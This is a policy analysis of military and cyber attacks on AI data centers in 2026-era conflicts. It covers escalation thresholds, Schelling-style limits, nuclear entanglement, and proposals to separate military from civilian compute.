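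Present norms favor AI projects over those who would sabotage them. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centers as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments understand the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Norms can change that much, but this change would have to make it acceptable to attack buildings that people use every day. Cyberattacks, which governments already partly accept, would probably become fully acceptable long before missile strikes did. Delaney thinks strikes would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

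In his own article, which takes account of Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it could look more escalatory than the attacker intended. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on an escalation ladder and keep discussing red lines, which would reduce this danger but not remove it.

Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage and, if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that the whole argument holds.

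The same figures imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would carry out serious sabotage and the United States would not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that even someone who takes MAIM seriously can see a considerable chance of a dangerous outcome. If the sabotage caused heavy civilian losses, his estimate of the chance that the United States would back down might also be too high, since voters and legislators would be more likely to demand retaliation.

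### Resilience instead of sabotage

Other RAND researchers have studied what happens if both countries adopt sabotage and how to avoid it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma that the United States and China play once. Their economies would grow most if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging whatever the other does, so they end up sabotaging each other. In this model, the harm from mutual sabotage is lost growth, even if each government acted for the sake of its security. Because the game has only one round, it leaves out how fear of later retaliation might make cooperation worthwhile.

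Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026) draws on the Cold War experience of stabilizing the nuclear rivalry. It proposes making the American AI ecosystem resilient enough to deter an attack and to keep developing if one came, which is deterrence by denial used by the defender. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid some forms of hardening, because a rival could see them as a drastic escalation.

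The nuclear precedent only partly supports resilience. A missile that can survive an attack lets its owner wait and doesn't grow more powerful in the meantime, whereas a training cluster that can survive an attack keeps producing better models. A rival that mainly fears for its banks and public services can copy the protection, which makes both countries safer. But if the rival fears an AI monopoly, the protection gives it a reason to attack before the work is finished.

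## Does the dual character lower the threshold for attack or for retaliation?

Fear of an AI monopoly is only one reason to attack data centers, and the governments that did so in 2026 gave more ordinary ones. Whatever the reason, the danger depends on two thresholds: what it takes for a government to strike compute at all, and what it takes for the victim to retaliate with a wider attack than the one it suffered, for instance by bombing ports after losing a server hall.

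Having military and civilian users in the same data center probably makes a government more willing to attack it, at least if the government is already at war. The effect on retaliation is harder to predict, because civilian losses give the victim more reason to retaliate widely, while the small number of deaths gives it less. Mixed use also makes the attacker more likely to misjudge the victim's response.

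The two thresholds are connected through the attacker's expectations. Suppose an attack would gain the attacker G and would cost it E in lost trade, angry allies and other consequences short of retaliation. If the victim retaliates with probability p, and the retaliation would cost K, attacking pays when:

G > E + pK

A victim that retaliates readily makes p high, which should discourage the attack. But this only works if the attacker estimates p correctly.

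### Why an attack may look cheap

Yandex reported no injuries when drones disabled several modules of its Kaluga data center, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. A government that can do expensive damage without killing anyone can expect fewer protests from its allies and voters, which lowers E. It may also expect milder retaliation.

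An attack on a dual-use data center will usually have a military justification. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), a Russian state media report, counted six strikes on five data centers in the Defense Ministry's announcements for October. It described all five as supporting the Ukrainian army. The report is good evidence only of what Moscow claims, but it shows how easily a government can make the same claim about one commercial provider after another.

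Governments under attack may strengthen the case for attacking their own data centers. In November, President Putin ordered Russian data centers to reserve capacity for state IT systems, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026). This could help ministries recover after a strike, but it also gives Ukraine an argument for attacking almost any large data center in Russia, even though much state computing has nothing to do with the army.

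The attacker can use drones, conventional missiles or malware, so it doesn't have to consider nuclear weapons. It can also be vague about what it did. After the strike on Sasovo, Zelensky told reporters that Ukraine always responds "in mirror-like fashion" but that he couldn't share all the details.

In a long war, a data center may be just one more target, as it was for Russia and Ukraine, but two countries at peace have no wartime target list to add it to.

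*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of war as high in a world where states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, and as medium in one where private companies continue under light regulation. These ratings are the judgment of two researchers who favor an international halt to advanced AI. The paper also lists whether sabotage would prompt further escalation as an open research question, so the high rating is best read as a warning.

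### Why it may look expensive

An attacker might damage its own economy by destroying an American cloud region, because foreign companies rent space in these regions and foreign investors own shares in the companies that run them. If China destroyed one, some of the losses would probably fall on Chinese exporters and China's trading partners, and these losses would raise E.

The wars of 2026 barely test this argument. Russia and Ukraine had little trade left to lose. Iran attacked data centers in the Emirates, long one of its main trading partners, but it was already under American and Israeli bombardment, and a government in that position may not worry much about trade.

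Fear of reprisal should also restrain a government whose own data centers are exposed and hard to replace. Russia fits this description. The Moscow Times reports that Russia's AI industry was already short of chips and electricity before the October strikes. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* (2026) cites Kommersant as reporting that about 90 percent of the available cloud capacity in Russia was in use. Russia nevertheless began its campaign against Ukrainian data centers in September.

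Moscow may have set p too low because Ukraine had carried out no confirmed major drone attack on a Russian data center before October 8. But Cyprus Mail's *Drones hit Yandex site in first major attack on Russian data hub* (2026) reports that in August, Putin gave the state power to take over critical infrastructure whose owners had failed to protect it from drones. He clearly knew that Russian businesses were within reach of drones. Russia may instead have decided that the campaign was worth the losses.

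The threat of reprisal in kind is weakest against a country with few data centers. In Good Authority, a political science publication, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described a similar problem with cyberattacks. The United States depends far more on digital systems than North Korea does, so it may be unable to respond to a North Korean cyberattack with proportional damage by the same means.

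A state attacked by a rival with few data centers of its own can either absorb the loss or retaliate against a different type of target. Inequality in compute can therefore lower the threshold for a first attack and widen the response beyond data centers.

### When the attacker counts only the military damage

Suppose a government will retaliate if it suffers more than 10 units of harm. Its enemy bombs a mixed-use data center and expects no retaliation because it counts only the military harm, which is 6 units. The victim also counts 8 units of civilian harm, which brings the total to 14, so it retaliates.

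If M is the military loss, C is the civilian loss and T is the victim's threshold, this mistake happens when:

M ≤ T < M + C

The military loss alone doesn't exceed the threshold, but the total loss does. The table keeps the threshold at 10 and changes the target.

| Target | Military loss | Civilian loss | Victim's total | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated military site | 6 | 0 | 6 | No retaliation, as the attacker expected |
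| Data center with a few civilian customers | 6 | 3 | 9 | No retaliation, as the attacker expected |
| Data center with many civilian customers | 6 | 8 | 14 | Retaliation that the attacker did not expect |
| Data center that is vital to the army | 12 | 8 | 20 | Retaliation, as the attacker expected |

An attacker can make this mistake without ignoring civilians completely. In the third row, it would foresee the retaliation only if it counted more than half of the civilian loss, because 6 + 0.5 × 8 is exactly 10.

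Legal advice could contribute to the error, because lawyers may leave out losses such as two days of failed card payments. A planner could easily mistake a careful legal assessment for a forecast of how angry the victim will be. An attacker may also not know who rents the other halls.

Losses can also build up over several attacks. If each of two strikes does 3 units of military harm and 4 of civilian harm, the victim has lost 7 units after the first and 14 after the second. An attacker that counts only the military harm puts the totals at 3 and 6. If the victim did not retaliate after the first strike, the attacker may think it has found a safe level of violence.

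Russia's campaign in September partly fits this pattern. Russia's Defense Ministry described the targets as military, Ukraine's foreign minister described them as civilian infrastructure, and Ukraine then attacked Yandex. But there is no public evidence that the retaliation surprised Moscow. Ukraine also retaliated in kind, so the case doesn't show a victim widening the war because of civilian losses.

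Real governments don't have a fixed threshold for retaliation. A cabinet may not know what it will tolerate until an attack happens, and it may hide what it does know to keep enemies cautious. The example only shows that two governments could agree on every physical effect of a strike and still disagree about whether it called for retaliation.

### Limits that both sides can recognize

If neither side can calculate what the other will tolerate, they need limits both can recognize without calculating. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling asked people to imagine having to meet someone in New York when they had not agreed on a place or time and couldn't communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. People chose the station because they expected the other person to expect it, even though it was not obviously more convenient than other places.

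Enemies who want to keep a war limited may be unable to negotiate or to trust what they hear. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling argued that the limits most likely to hold are simple, conspicuous, and based on the kind of action rather than the amount. One of his examples is poison gas, which Germany and the Western Allies did not use against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Both sides could understand "no gas" without explanation, but if the limit had been "some gas", they might have disagreed about how much, where and against whom.

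Even very violent wars can have limits. In an extract reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling contrasts unconditional surrender with unconditional extermination. Once the Second World War had turned against them, Japan and Germany could no longer win, but they could still make victory more painful for the United States, so both sides had something to gain by stopping.

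Schelling argued that the amount of damage is only part of what makes an action look like escalation. Farrell and Glaser (2018) apply this to cyberattacks. They accept that a government should consider the effects of its response, but think effects alone are too simple a guide. States may see one form of retaliation as more escalatory than another even if both do equal damage. A government that loses a data center to malware and answers with a missile could therefore seem to have escalated, even if it destroys only as many servers as it lost.

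The homeland border is one of the most conspicuous limits in a war between the United States and China. *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare* (Sugden, 2021) examines how nuclear powers might come to strike each other's homelands with conventional weapons, and how each sees the other's firebreak between conventional and nuclear war. A missile attack on a data center in Virginia would cross that limit whatever the building was used for.

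### Could "data centers only" be such a limit?

If a rule of "data centers only" means that the two sides attack nothing else, the war between Russia and Ukraine clearly had no such rule. On October 9, the day of the strike on Yandex in Kaluga, Ukraine's General Staff also reported strikes on a research institute for missile launch complexes and a plant that makes components of cruise missile fuel, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026).

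On November 3, Russia carried out its largest attack of the year on Ukraine's energy system, using 289 drones, 59 cruise missiles and 17 ballistic missiles. Ukraine's energy minister said three of the drones targeted a substation critical to the stable operation of the Khmelnytskyi nuclear power plant, according to The Kyiv Independent. Euronews' *Russian drone strikes hit Ukraine's energy, rail and civilian infrastructure, causing deaths* (2026) reported that Russian drones were still hitting energy and rail targets in late November.

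The phrase could also describe a narrower rule, under which a country that loses data centers retaliates only against data centers. Some evidence supports this. Zelensky's remark about mirror-like responses describes such a rule, and Ukraine chose the same type of target that Russia had been attacking. The October counts were also the same, at five data centers on each side, but that may be a coincidence, since Sputnik was counting one ministry's announcements and Ukraine's five included a site still under construction.

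Russia's attack on the energy system in November is only weak evidence against the narrower rule. Russia had resumed its large attacks on Ukrainian energy at the end of the summer, before Ukraine hit Yandex, and had attacked the power grid in earlier years as winter approached. It probably would have attacked the grid that November even if Ukraine had not hit Yandex's servers.

A more serious problem is that the category itself has no clear boundary. In late September, Russian forces also struck the office of the mobile operator Kyivstar and the Parkovy telecommunications center, according to CNews. Ukraine could reasonably class these with data centers or treat them as a different kind of target. A data center also looks much like a warehouse, and both sides were bombing warehouses. In Sasovo, Yandex's servers stood on the grounds of a machine-tool plant.

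Limits on one type of target can hold for a while if someone enforces them. Ukraine stopped attacking Russian refineries for two weeks in October, reportedly because President Trump demanded it, according to the Polish news report *Ukraińcy trafiają tysiąc kilometrów od frontu. Kolejna ciężka noc dla Rosjan* (RMF24). Zelensky also said Ukraine could stop if Washington supplied missiles for its Patriot air defenses. But drones set fire to oil facilities near St. Petersburg on October 18, probably during the pause, so the limit apparently did not cover all oil infrastructure.

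Ukraine resumed the refinery strikes at the end of the month. By November 18, according to Reuters figures cited by RMF24, Ukrainian attacks had disrupted or stopped 15 of Russia's 35 largest refineries. The pause therefore depended on an outside power with a lot of influence over one side. The United States and China would have no outside power in that position.

National borders have been a clearer limit on attacks than the type of target. Russia has not openly bombed the buildings in allied European countries that hold copies of Ukrainian data, though the fire at the Starlink station near Warsaw may be an exception.

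But Iran ignored this limit in the Gulf, and UNIDIR warns that other governments might feel compelled to strike data centers in neutral states to cut off an enemy's access to computing.

Schelling's comparison with gas suggests that the simplest limit is "no data centers". Iran, Russia and Ukraine have already broken it, and they may find it difficult to agree on how many strikes to allow instead. The United States and China have not bombed each other's data centers, so they could still adopt that limit. Cyberattacks would test it first, because a temporary intrusion into a data center is less obviously an attack than a bombing is.

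### When a strike looks like preparation for nuclear war

Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, examines a more dangerous kind of misreading. Nuclear powers depend on command, control, communication and intelligence systems, many of which serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An early-warning satellite, for example, can detect nuclear missiles and help defend against conventional ones. An enemy in a conventional war may want to destroy the satellite to weaken that conventional defense, but doing so would also damage the victim's ability to see a nuclear attack coming.

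Acton (*For Better or for Worse*, 2019) calls these "incidental attacks". He thinks the danger is growing in any war between the United States and either China or Russia, because conventional weapons are getting better at reaching such systems and all three countries plan to attack them. The United States also relies more on dual-use systems, and has fewer spares, than it did during the Cold War.

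*Escalation through Entanglement* describes three ways in which an incidental attack could lead to nuclear war, one of which is ordinary crisis instability. In Acton's example, China has decided to launch its missiles on warning of an attack. If the United States destroyed Chinese warning systems to help its conventional forces, Beijing might fear that it could no longer launch in time.

Acton calls the second mechanism "misinterpreted warning". The victim sees the strike as preparation for a nuclear attack, although the attacker only wanted an advantage in the conventional war. The third is the "damage-limitation window". The victim may not expect a nuclear attack soon, but worries that it is losing the means to limit the damage from a later one. It might act while it still has them, for example by attacking the enemy's missiles before they can launch.

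The systems Acton describes have two military uses, one nuclear and one conventional, whereas a mixed-use data center has military and civilian users. A data center that runs a bank's software and an army's payroll is therefore not entangled in Acton's sense. His account would apply to a data center only if it did something that mattered in a nuclear war.

| What the data center runs | What the victim might fear after losing it | Does Acton's account apply? |
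|---|---|---|
| Card payments and army payroll | Pressure on its society or its soldiers | No |
| Targeting software for conventional strikes | A larger conventional attack | Only if the software also supports nuclear forces |
| Software that combines radar and satellite data for nuclear warning | An enemy blinding it before a nuclear attack | Yes, as misinterpreted warning |
| Software that searches for the enemy's mobile nuclear missiles | Losing its chance to destroy them before launch | Yes, as the damage-limitation window |

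The last two rows describe possibilities. Governments don't publish where they run such software, and they have strong reasons to keep nuclear warning on dedicated systems. But a dedicated system could share a power supply or a network connection with a commercial data center. Someone who attacked the data center could then interrupt nuclear warning without knowing the two were connected.

The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review tried to deter conventional strikes on nuclear command systems by threatening a possible nuclear response. Acton considers the threat disproportionate and thinks enemies might dismiss it as bluster. The threat also can't deter an attacker that doesn't know the data center has a nuclear role.

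*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* points out that a government could also mistake cyber espionage for the start of an attack, and that malware could spread by accident from conventional military systems to nuclear ones. Commercial clouds could make both more likely if nuclear-related software ever ran on them, since a spy looking for one customer's data might have to break into equipment that other customers share.

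In *Entanglement*, the Russian specialists Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov warn that even a local conventional war could escalate quickly and unintentionally into a global nuclear one. They think politicians and military experts, including Russian ones, underestimate this danger because they assume escalation would be deliberate. An attacker with no nuclear intentions may similarly assume that its enemy knows this.

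No government has started a nuclear war in this way, so Acton's mechanisms remain untested. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons after Ukraine's strikes on October 9 reportedly hit a Russian center for dismantling intercontinental missiles. But such a center has no part in warning or command, so its loss would give Moscow little reason to expect a nuclear attack.

Acton suggests that teaching officers about entanglement would reduce the risk, because a victim that knew about incidental attacks might consider a less alarming explanation. The same training should help with data centers, since a military harmed by an attack on one could consider that the attacker might have meant to disrupt a bank that used the same facility.

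### What experiments have found

Kreps and Schneider tested whether escalation depends only on damage, in which case people would respond the same way to a cyberattack and a missile strike that killed the same number of people. In their survey experiment, published in full in 2019, almost 1,100 Americans each read about an imaginary attack on US infrastructure. The target was a power plant, according to Schneider (2018), in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*. The attack was cyber, conventional or nuclear, and it caused economic damage, deaths or radioactive fallout, which made nine combinations.

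In Good Authority, Kreps and Schneider reported how many people supported retaliatory air strikes after an attack that killed thousands of Americans.

| Type of attack | Support for air strikes |
|---|---|
| Cyber | 42 percent |
| Conventional | 55 percent |
| Nuclear | 62 percent |

If equal numbers of people read each of the nine scenarios, each percentage comes from about 120 people. The 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks then has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the real gap could range from very small to about 25 points. The 7-point gap between conventional and nuclear attacks could easily be due to chance. Kreps and Schneider found the difference for cyberattacks statistically significant overall, but the figures are too rough to predict how much milder a response would be.

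The experiment supports Schelling's view that people care about the type of attack as well as the damage. Kreps and Schneider suggested that Americans might be unable to imagine a cyberattack that killed thousands, or might find it less frightening because it involves no bombs and the deaths come days later. *Responding to Uncertainty* notes that the reason for the difference is still unclear, and considers whether the secrecy of an attack affects support for retaliation.

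An attack on a data center would probably kill far fewer people than the attack in the table. *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) gives a better idea of how the public might respond to one. In the study, 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel watched television news reports about imaginary attacks on infrastructure. Cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation only when they killed people.

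This suggests that many citizens would tolerate a cyberattack on a data center that only interrupted payments. It is weaker evidence of how they would react to a missile strike, which people can see and which Americans in the other experiment were more willing to answer with force. Public opinion might also change if the outage lasted weeks, or if people learned that someone had died because a hospital's systems had failed.

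### Wargames

Wargames ask people to make decisions in a crisis instead of only stating opinions. According to Kreps and Schneider, evidence from such games suggests that American decision-makers are more likely to ignore cyberattacks than to respond with military force. In *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) reached a similar conclusion from simulations and surveys. They found that cyber operations offered participants an "offramp" from escalation, a way to respond to a crisis without using force.

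For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a game with 580 players to see how cyber operations affect nuclear crises. In some versions the players could hack the enemy's nuclear command systems, and in some their own systems were vulnerable. Players who feared that the enemy might hack them did not rush to use nuclear weapons. The greater danger came from players who were confident that they could hack the enemy and became more willing to attack its nuclear forces.

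The same overconfidence could lower the threshold for attacking compute. A government that believed it could disable a rival's training cluster without disrupting nearby civilian customers would expect little retaliation and might attack. But the game concerned nuclear command, so it can't show how players would treat a commercial data center.

Players in crisis games have long avoided nuclear war. A participant in some of the early American games told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that he had expected it to be easy to invent situations that would escalate to the brink of nuclear war, but after many games he found that players rarely came close to using nuclear weapons. This is mildly reassuring, but the players may have had less to fear than leaders under attack would.

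### What this can't show about leaders

Kreps and Schneider recruited their respondents through Mechanical Turk, an online labor market. A president deciding whether to retaliate would have secret intelligence, military advisers and responsibility for what happened next. Public support can make a threat more credible, and opposition can make an attack politically damaging, but neither determines what a leader will do. Leaders can also change public opinion by how they describe an attack.

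The surveys also come from democracies, so they give an American planner little basis for predicting how Beijing would respond to the bombing of a Chinese data center. Public anger may matter in China, but its leaders don't face competitive elections.

Average results from war games can also mislead. Even if most players show restraint, the few people making the decision in a real crisis might be unusually aggressive or afraid. A game that ended in nuclear war once in a hundred runs would look very stable, but a government should not accept those odds.

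An Atlantic Council analysis argues that cyber campaigns below the level of armed conflict tend not to escalate, but finds no empirical evidence that this holds in a military crisis. A government relying on evidence from peacetime hacking could therefore decide to sabotage a rival's compute during a crisis, when doing so is most dangerous.

In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), Schneider said that almost all beliefs about nuclear policy rest on theories. The same is true of beliefs about how a nuclear power would respond to losing a major AI data center. The scenario exercise that Stokes recommended in his CNAS study would at least put American officials in the relevant situation, but the people playing China would still have to guess how much China's leaders valued the data center and what those leaders thought the Americans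 were trying to destroy.

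## Could states separate military from civilian compute?

Players in such an exercise would have less to guess about if soldiers and civilians used different data centers. A strike on a data center used only by an army would look much more like counterforce, and a strike on one used only by civilians would be hard to explain as anything but an attack on society. Governments could try to restore the distinction between counterforce and countervalue in several ways, and could combine them.

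| Measure | What governments must keep apart | Who could check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated military data centers | Buildings, chips, power, cooling and networks | Satellites can show the site, but not whether the army still uses commercial clouds | Idle chips in peacetime, fewer places to move work in a war |
| Remote training campuses | Large sites from cities, and ideally from city power grids | Anyone with satellite images | More value in one place |
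| Declared lists of civilian sites | Military work from every listed building | Inspectors if both sides admit them, otherwise spies | Less spare capacity for the army, and a guide for an enemy that wants to hurt civilians |
| No-attack pledges | Nothing, if the pledge covers a site whatever it does | Anyone after a missile strike, perhaps only the victim after a cyberattack | Each side gives up a threat |

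### Data centers for armies alone

ICT4Peace recommends that states separate military from civilian clouds "as far as feasible" and cites South Korea's Defense Integrated Data Center as a useful example. Where full separation isn't possible, it recommends strict compartments for military data, models and inference, and for orchestration software, which decides which machine runs which job. If a company uses the same orchestration software for all its customers, the software could move military work into a civilian data center just because demand rose.

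Compartments are cheaper than new buildings, but they offer little protection against missiles. Even a separate building may depend on civilian utilities. Dave Wulf, a former Homeland Security official quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, warned that an attack on a water system or a substation could take down a data center that banks and hospitals rely on. If an army built its own data center but drew power from the town's substation, the substation would be a shared military and civilian target.

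Military bases are an obvious place for dedicated sites. Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman, said in September that he had worked with the Defense Department for months to build data centers on bases, according to The Straits Times' *US House advances first Bill addressing economic impact of data centre boom*. Data centers there would be clearly military if only the armed forces used them. But if companies rented space in them for commercial work, civilian services would be running inside a clear military target.

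Separation also wastes capacity, because an army needs much more computing in a crisis than in peacetime. Suppose it needs 10 units in peacetime and 40 in a crisis, while civilians need 100, of which 30 can wait. Separate systems would need 140 units in total. A shared cloud would need only 110, because civilians could postpone 30 units of work during the crisis.

| Arrangement | Units needed | After losing the 40 units the army was using |
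|---|---|---|
| Shared cloud | 110 | The army moves and keeps 40, and civilians fall to 30 |
| Separate, no military spare | 140 | The army has nothing, or takes 40 from civilians, who fall to 60 |
| Separate, with a full military spare | 180 | The army keeps 40 and civilians keep 100 |

The second row shows why separation might not last. An army that loses its only dedicated site will probably move its work to the commercial cloud, and the enemy will then have a reason to strike there. To stay separate after the first attack, the army needs a dedicated spare, which in this example requires 64 percent more compute than sharing would.

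These invented figures exaggerate the military's share. The Pentagon is a small customer, judging by its known cloud orders, so the extra cost to the country would be much lower. Getting the chips could be harder than paying for them. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for redundant data centers but notes that demand for AI compute already exceeds supply.

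An enemy could confirm that a military data center existed, but not that the army had stopped using commercial data centers, because outsiders can't see what runs in them. If the enemy suspected that the army also used commercial data centers, it might still bomb them.

### Civilian customers as a shield

Armies have ordinary reasons to rent cloud computing, so renting it doesn't imply that they are hiding behind civilians. DFRLab's *Critical Infrastructure and the Cloud* (2023) lists cost savings, easy expansion, and leaving security and upkeep to the provider. ICT4Peace adds that companies can often supply better technology than governments could build in the same time. Ukraine runs Delta, its battlefield management system, on a public cloud, according to RUSI.

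The cloud's resilience is easy to overrate, however. The World Economic Forum (2026), citing the Associated Press, notes that engineers design cloud services to survive failed components and outages, not missiles. A commercial cloud protects an army mainly if the army keeps copies in several places and the enemy doesn't know where they are.

Suppose a company has 20 interchangeable sites and the army keeps one copy of its software at each of two of them. An enemy that bombed two sites at random would have a 1 in 190 chance of destroying both copies. It would have to bomb 15 to have a better than even chance. If the army instead used two marked military sites, two successful strikes would be enough. Hiding the software among the company's sites therefore protects it very well. Although such a campaign would clearly be unlawful, an enemy determined to destroy the software might wreck most of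 the country's cloud in the process.

Civilian customers can also make a data center politically harder to attack. An enemy that only wants to disable targeting software may hesitate if the attack would also cut off a hospital. Attacking a clearly marked military site avoids that problem and raises fewer legal objections. A government that separates military from civilian compute to protect civilians therefore makes its armed forces easier to attack.

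Whether that is a good trade depends on the enemy. Civilian losses discourage an attacker that wants to avoid them, but an attacker trying to coerce a government may want to cause them, and would then find a mixed-use data center a more attractive target. Iran, Russia and Ukraine all struck data centers with many civilian customers in 2026, so mixed use is unreliable protection at best, though nobody can count the attacks it may have prevented.

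The choice is even harder if the other side does not separate. A country that moves its military work into marked buildings gives its enemy purely military targets, while the enemy's own targeting software may still run in the same data center as a bank's. Lawyers disagree about whether the law requires separation, so legal duty alone may not persuade a government to go first.

Marked military sites would also bring back an old problem of crisis stability. An army that depended on two known data centers would resemble the owner of a small, exposed missile force in Schelling's analysis. It might expect to lose them in the first hours of a war, which would give it a reason to act while its software still worked. Dedicated spares would also reduce that danger.

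### Training far from cities

Hendrycks and colleagues propose putting large AI data centers in remote areas, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack on an AI project would not endanger cities. They take this idea from the nuclear principle of "city avoidance."

This fits their wider plan to keep AI projects vulnerable. They compare it to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defenses so that both superpowers remained exposed to retaliation, and they want similar understandings against fortifying data centers. A rival can destroy a remote campus without killing many people, which makes the threat of sabotage more believable but also makes a real attack more tempting.

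Remote siting is probably the easiest measure to adopt, because training doesn't have to happen near users, and developers already have commercial reasons to build far from cities. In their Modern War Institute article, Vogt and Kollars report that companies are planning 67 percent of new US facilities in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. Local politics also favors remote sites. In a September poll by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, reported by The Straits Times, only 11 percent of Americans said they would support an AI data center in their community.

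Some remote campuses would also have their own power. A proposed 40,000-acre site in rural Utah includes a gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station for the data centers. An attack on that power station would not necessarily black out a city.

Moving a data center to a desert would save fewer lives than the comparison with silos suggests, because a conventional strike would probably kill few people wherever the building stood.

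Putting data centers in remote places does not reduce the economic loss from an attack, and very large campuses there could increase it. At the average construction cost for 2025, the 11-gigawatt site planned in Texas would contain nearly $118 billion of buildings and equipment, excluding chips.

Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, instead want governments to prioritize spreading data centers out. This partly conflicts with remote siting. Ten medium-sized sites would limit the loss from any one strike, but some would probably be closer to towns. Developers also prefer to keep the chips for a large training run together.

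It is also hard to tell from a data center's remote location who uses its chips. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a site 2,000 kilometers away adds about 20 milliseconds to a round trip. That delay hardly matters for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer. So a campus built for training could later serve millions of civilians or an army's analysts.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system inside a data center could read the code there and report only whether the site was creating dangerous new models, without revealing company secrets, though they call this speculative. They also suggest that chips could carry firmware, or built-in control software, that stops them from switching between training and inference without permission. Even if both tools worked perfectly, a rival could tell training from inference but not whether an inference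 site served military or civilian users.

### Lists of civilian sites

A government could instead declare which data centers support hospitals, payment systems and public services, and promise to keep military work out of them. This would require new contracts and rules for moving work between sites, but few new buildings.

An enemy could use a list of civilian data centers either to avoid harming civilians or to target them. The list could also endanger unlisted data centers, because an enemy might treat them all as military despite the legal presumption of civilian status. A large country could reduce this risk by listing more data centers, but it would then have to keep more of them free of military work.

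Inspectors could visit, but they would learn only what was running that day, and few governments would welcome foreign officials into the systems of their largest banks. Without inspectors, states would be honest mainly for fear of losing the protection. An enemy that intercepted drone video on its way to one listed site would have reason to distrust the whole list. A short list of sites that an army has little need for is therefore more likely to last.

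### The India–Pakistan agreement

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear sites for more than thirty years under an agreement not to attack them. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) traces the agreement's origins to 1981, when Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq. Pakistan then received intelligence reports that India might attack Pakistani nuclear sites. In 1983 Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond to an attack by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. The two countries' leaders publicly promised in 1985 not to attack such sites, and their governments signed the agreement on December 31, 1988.

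The *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 1988) is barely a page long. It requires each country to refrain from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" nuclear installations in the other. It covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and places that store significant quantities of radioactive material. Every January 1, the two countries exchange the latitude and longitude of their sites.

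In 2026, India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear installations for the 35th consecutive time (News On AIR, *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement*, 2026). They did so less than eight months after four days of fighting between them (GKToday, *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations List*, 2026).

The agreement requires very little information. It does not distinguish military sites from civilian ones, and Mehmood argues that each side may leave out any site it wants to keep secret. The only public lists, from 1999, give coordinates to the nearest minute. Mehmood calculates that if a state deliberately displaced the coordinates, a listed site could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of up to six kilometers, or an area of up to 113 square kilometers.

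The agreement has no inspections either. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts, but dropped the request because India feared it would lead to inspections. NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* notes that the agreement has no compliance measures and that each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete.

Mehmood found no verified case since 1988 of either country attacking the other's nuclear sites or planning to. This is weak evidence that the agreement works, since war plans are secret and fear of retaliation might have prevented an attack anyway. Toby Dalton, a critic whom Mehmood cites, considers the agreement's value largely symbolic. According to Mehmood, both countries also seem to have spent less on air defenses around these sites and kept them at normal alert, which is better evidence because it suggests that their armed forces took the promise seriously.

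### Could the same promise protect data centers?

The agreement protects a site whatever the site is used for, and that is its most helpful feature for data centers. Under a similar pledge, neither side would have to prove whether an army rented one hall of a listed building.

But a pledge not to attack listed data centers would also create a reason to cheat. An enrichment plant has little immediate effect on a battle, while a data center running targeting software could affect one within hours. If the pledge protected that software, its owner would want to move as much military work as possible into listed buildings, which would give the enemy more reason to attack them. States also have a reason to spare reactors that doesn't apply to data centers, because bombing a reactor could spread radiation beyond the target.

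The agreement suits sites that rarely change, such as reactors, because each side must report changes as they happen. A data center's users can change in minutes, so a pledge that depended on use would need constant updates. Approximate locations would also work less well for data centers. Where they stand close together, a six-kilometer circle could cover many that neither side had meant to protect.

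The promise covers only sites "in the other country". If the United States and Iran had signed the same text for data centers, it would not have protected Amazon's buildings in the Emirates and Bahrain. Companies would also need a role, because they own most of the sites and decide where customers' work runs. ICT4Peace proposes that states, armed forces, companies and civil society work together to clarify how the law applies to military AI on private clouds, though this would commit them to much less than a pledge would.

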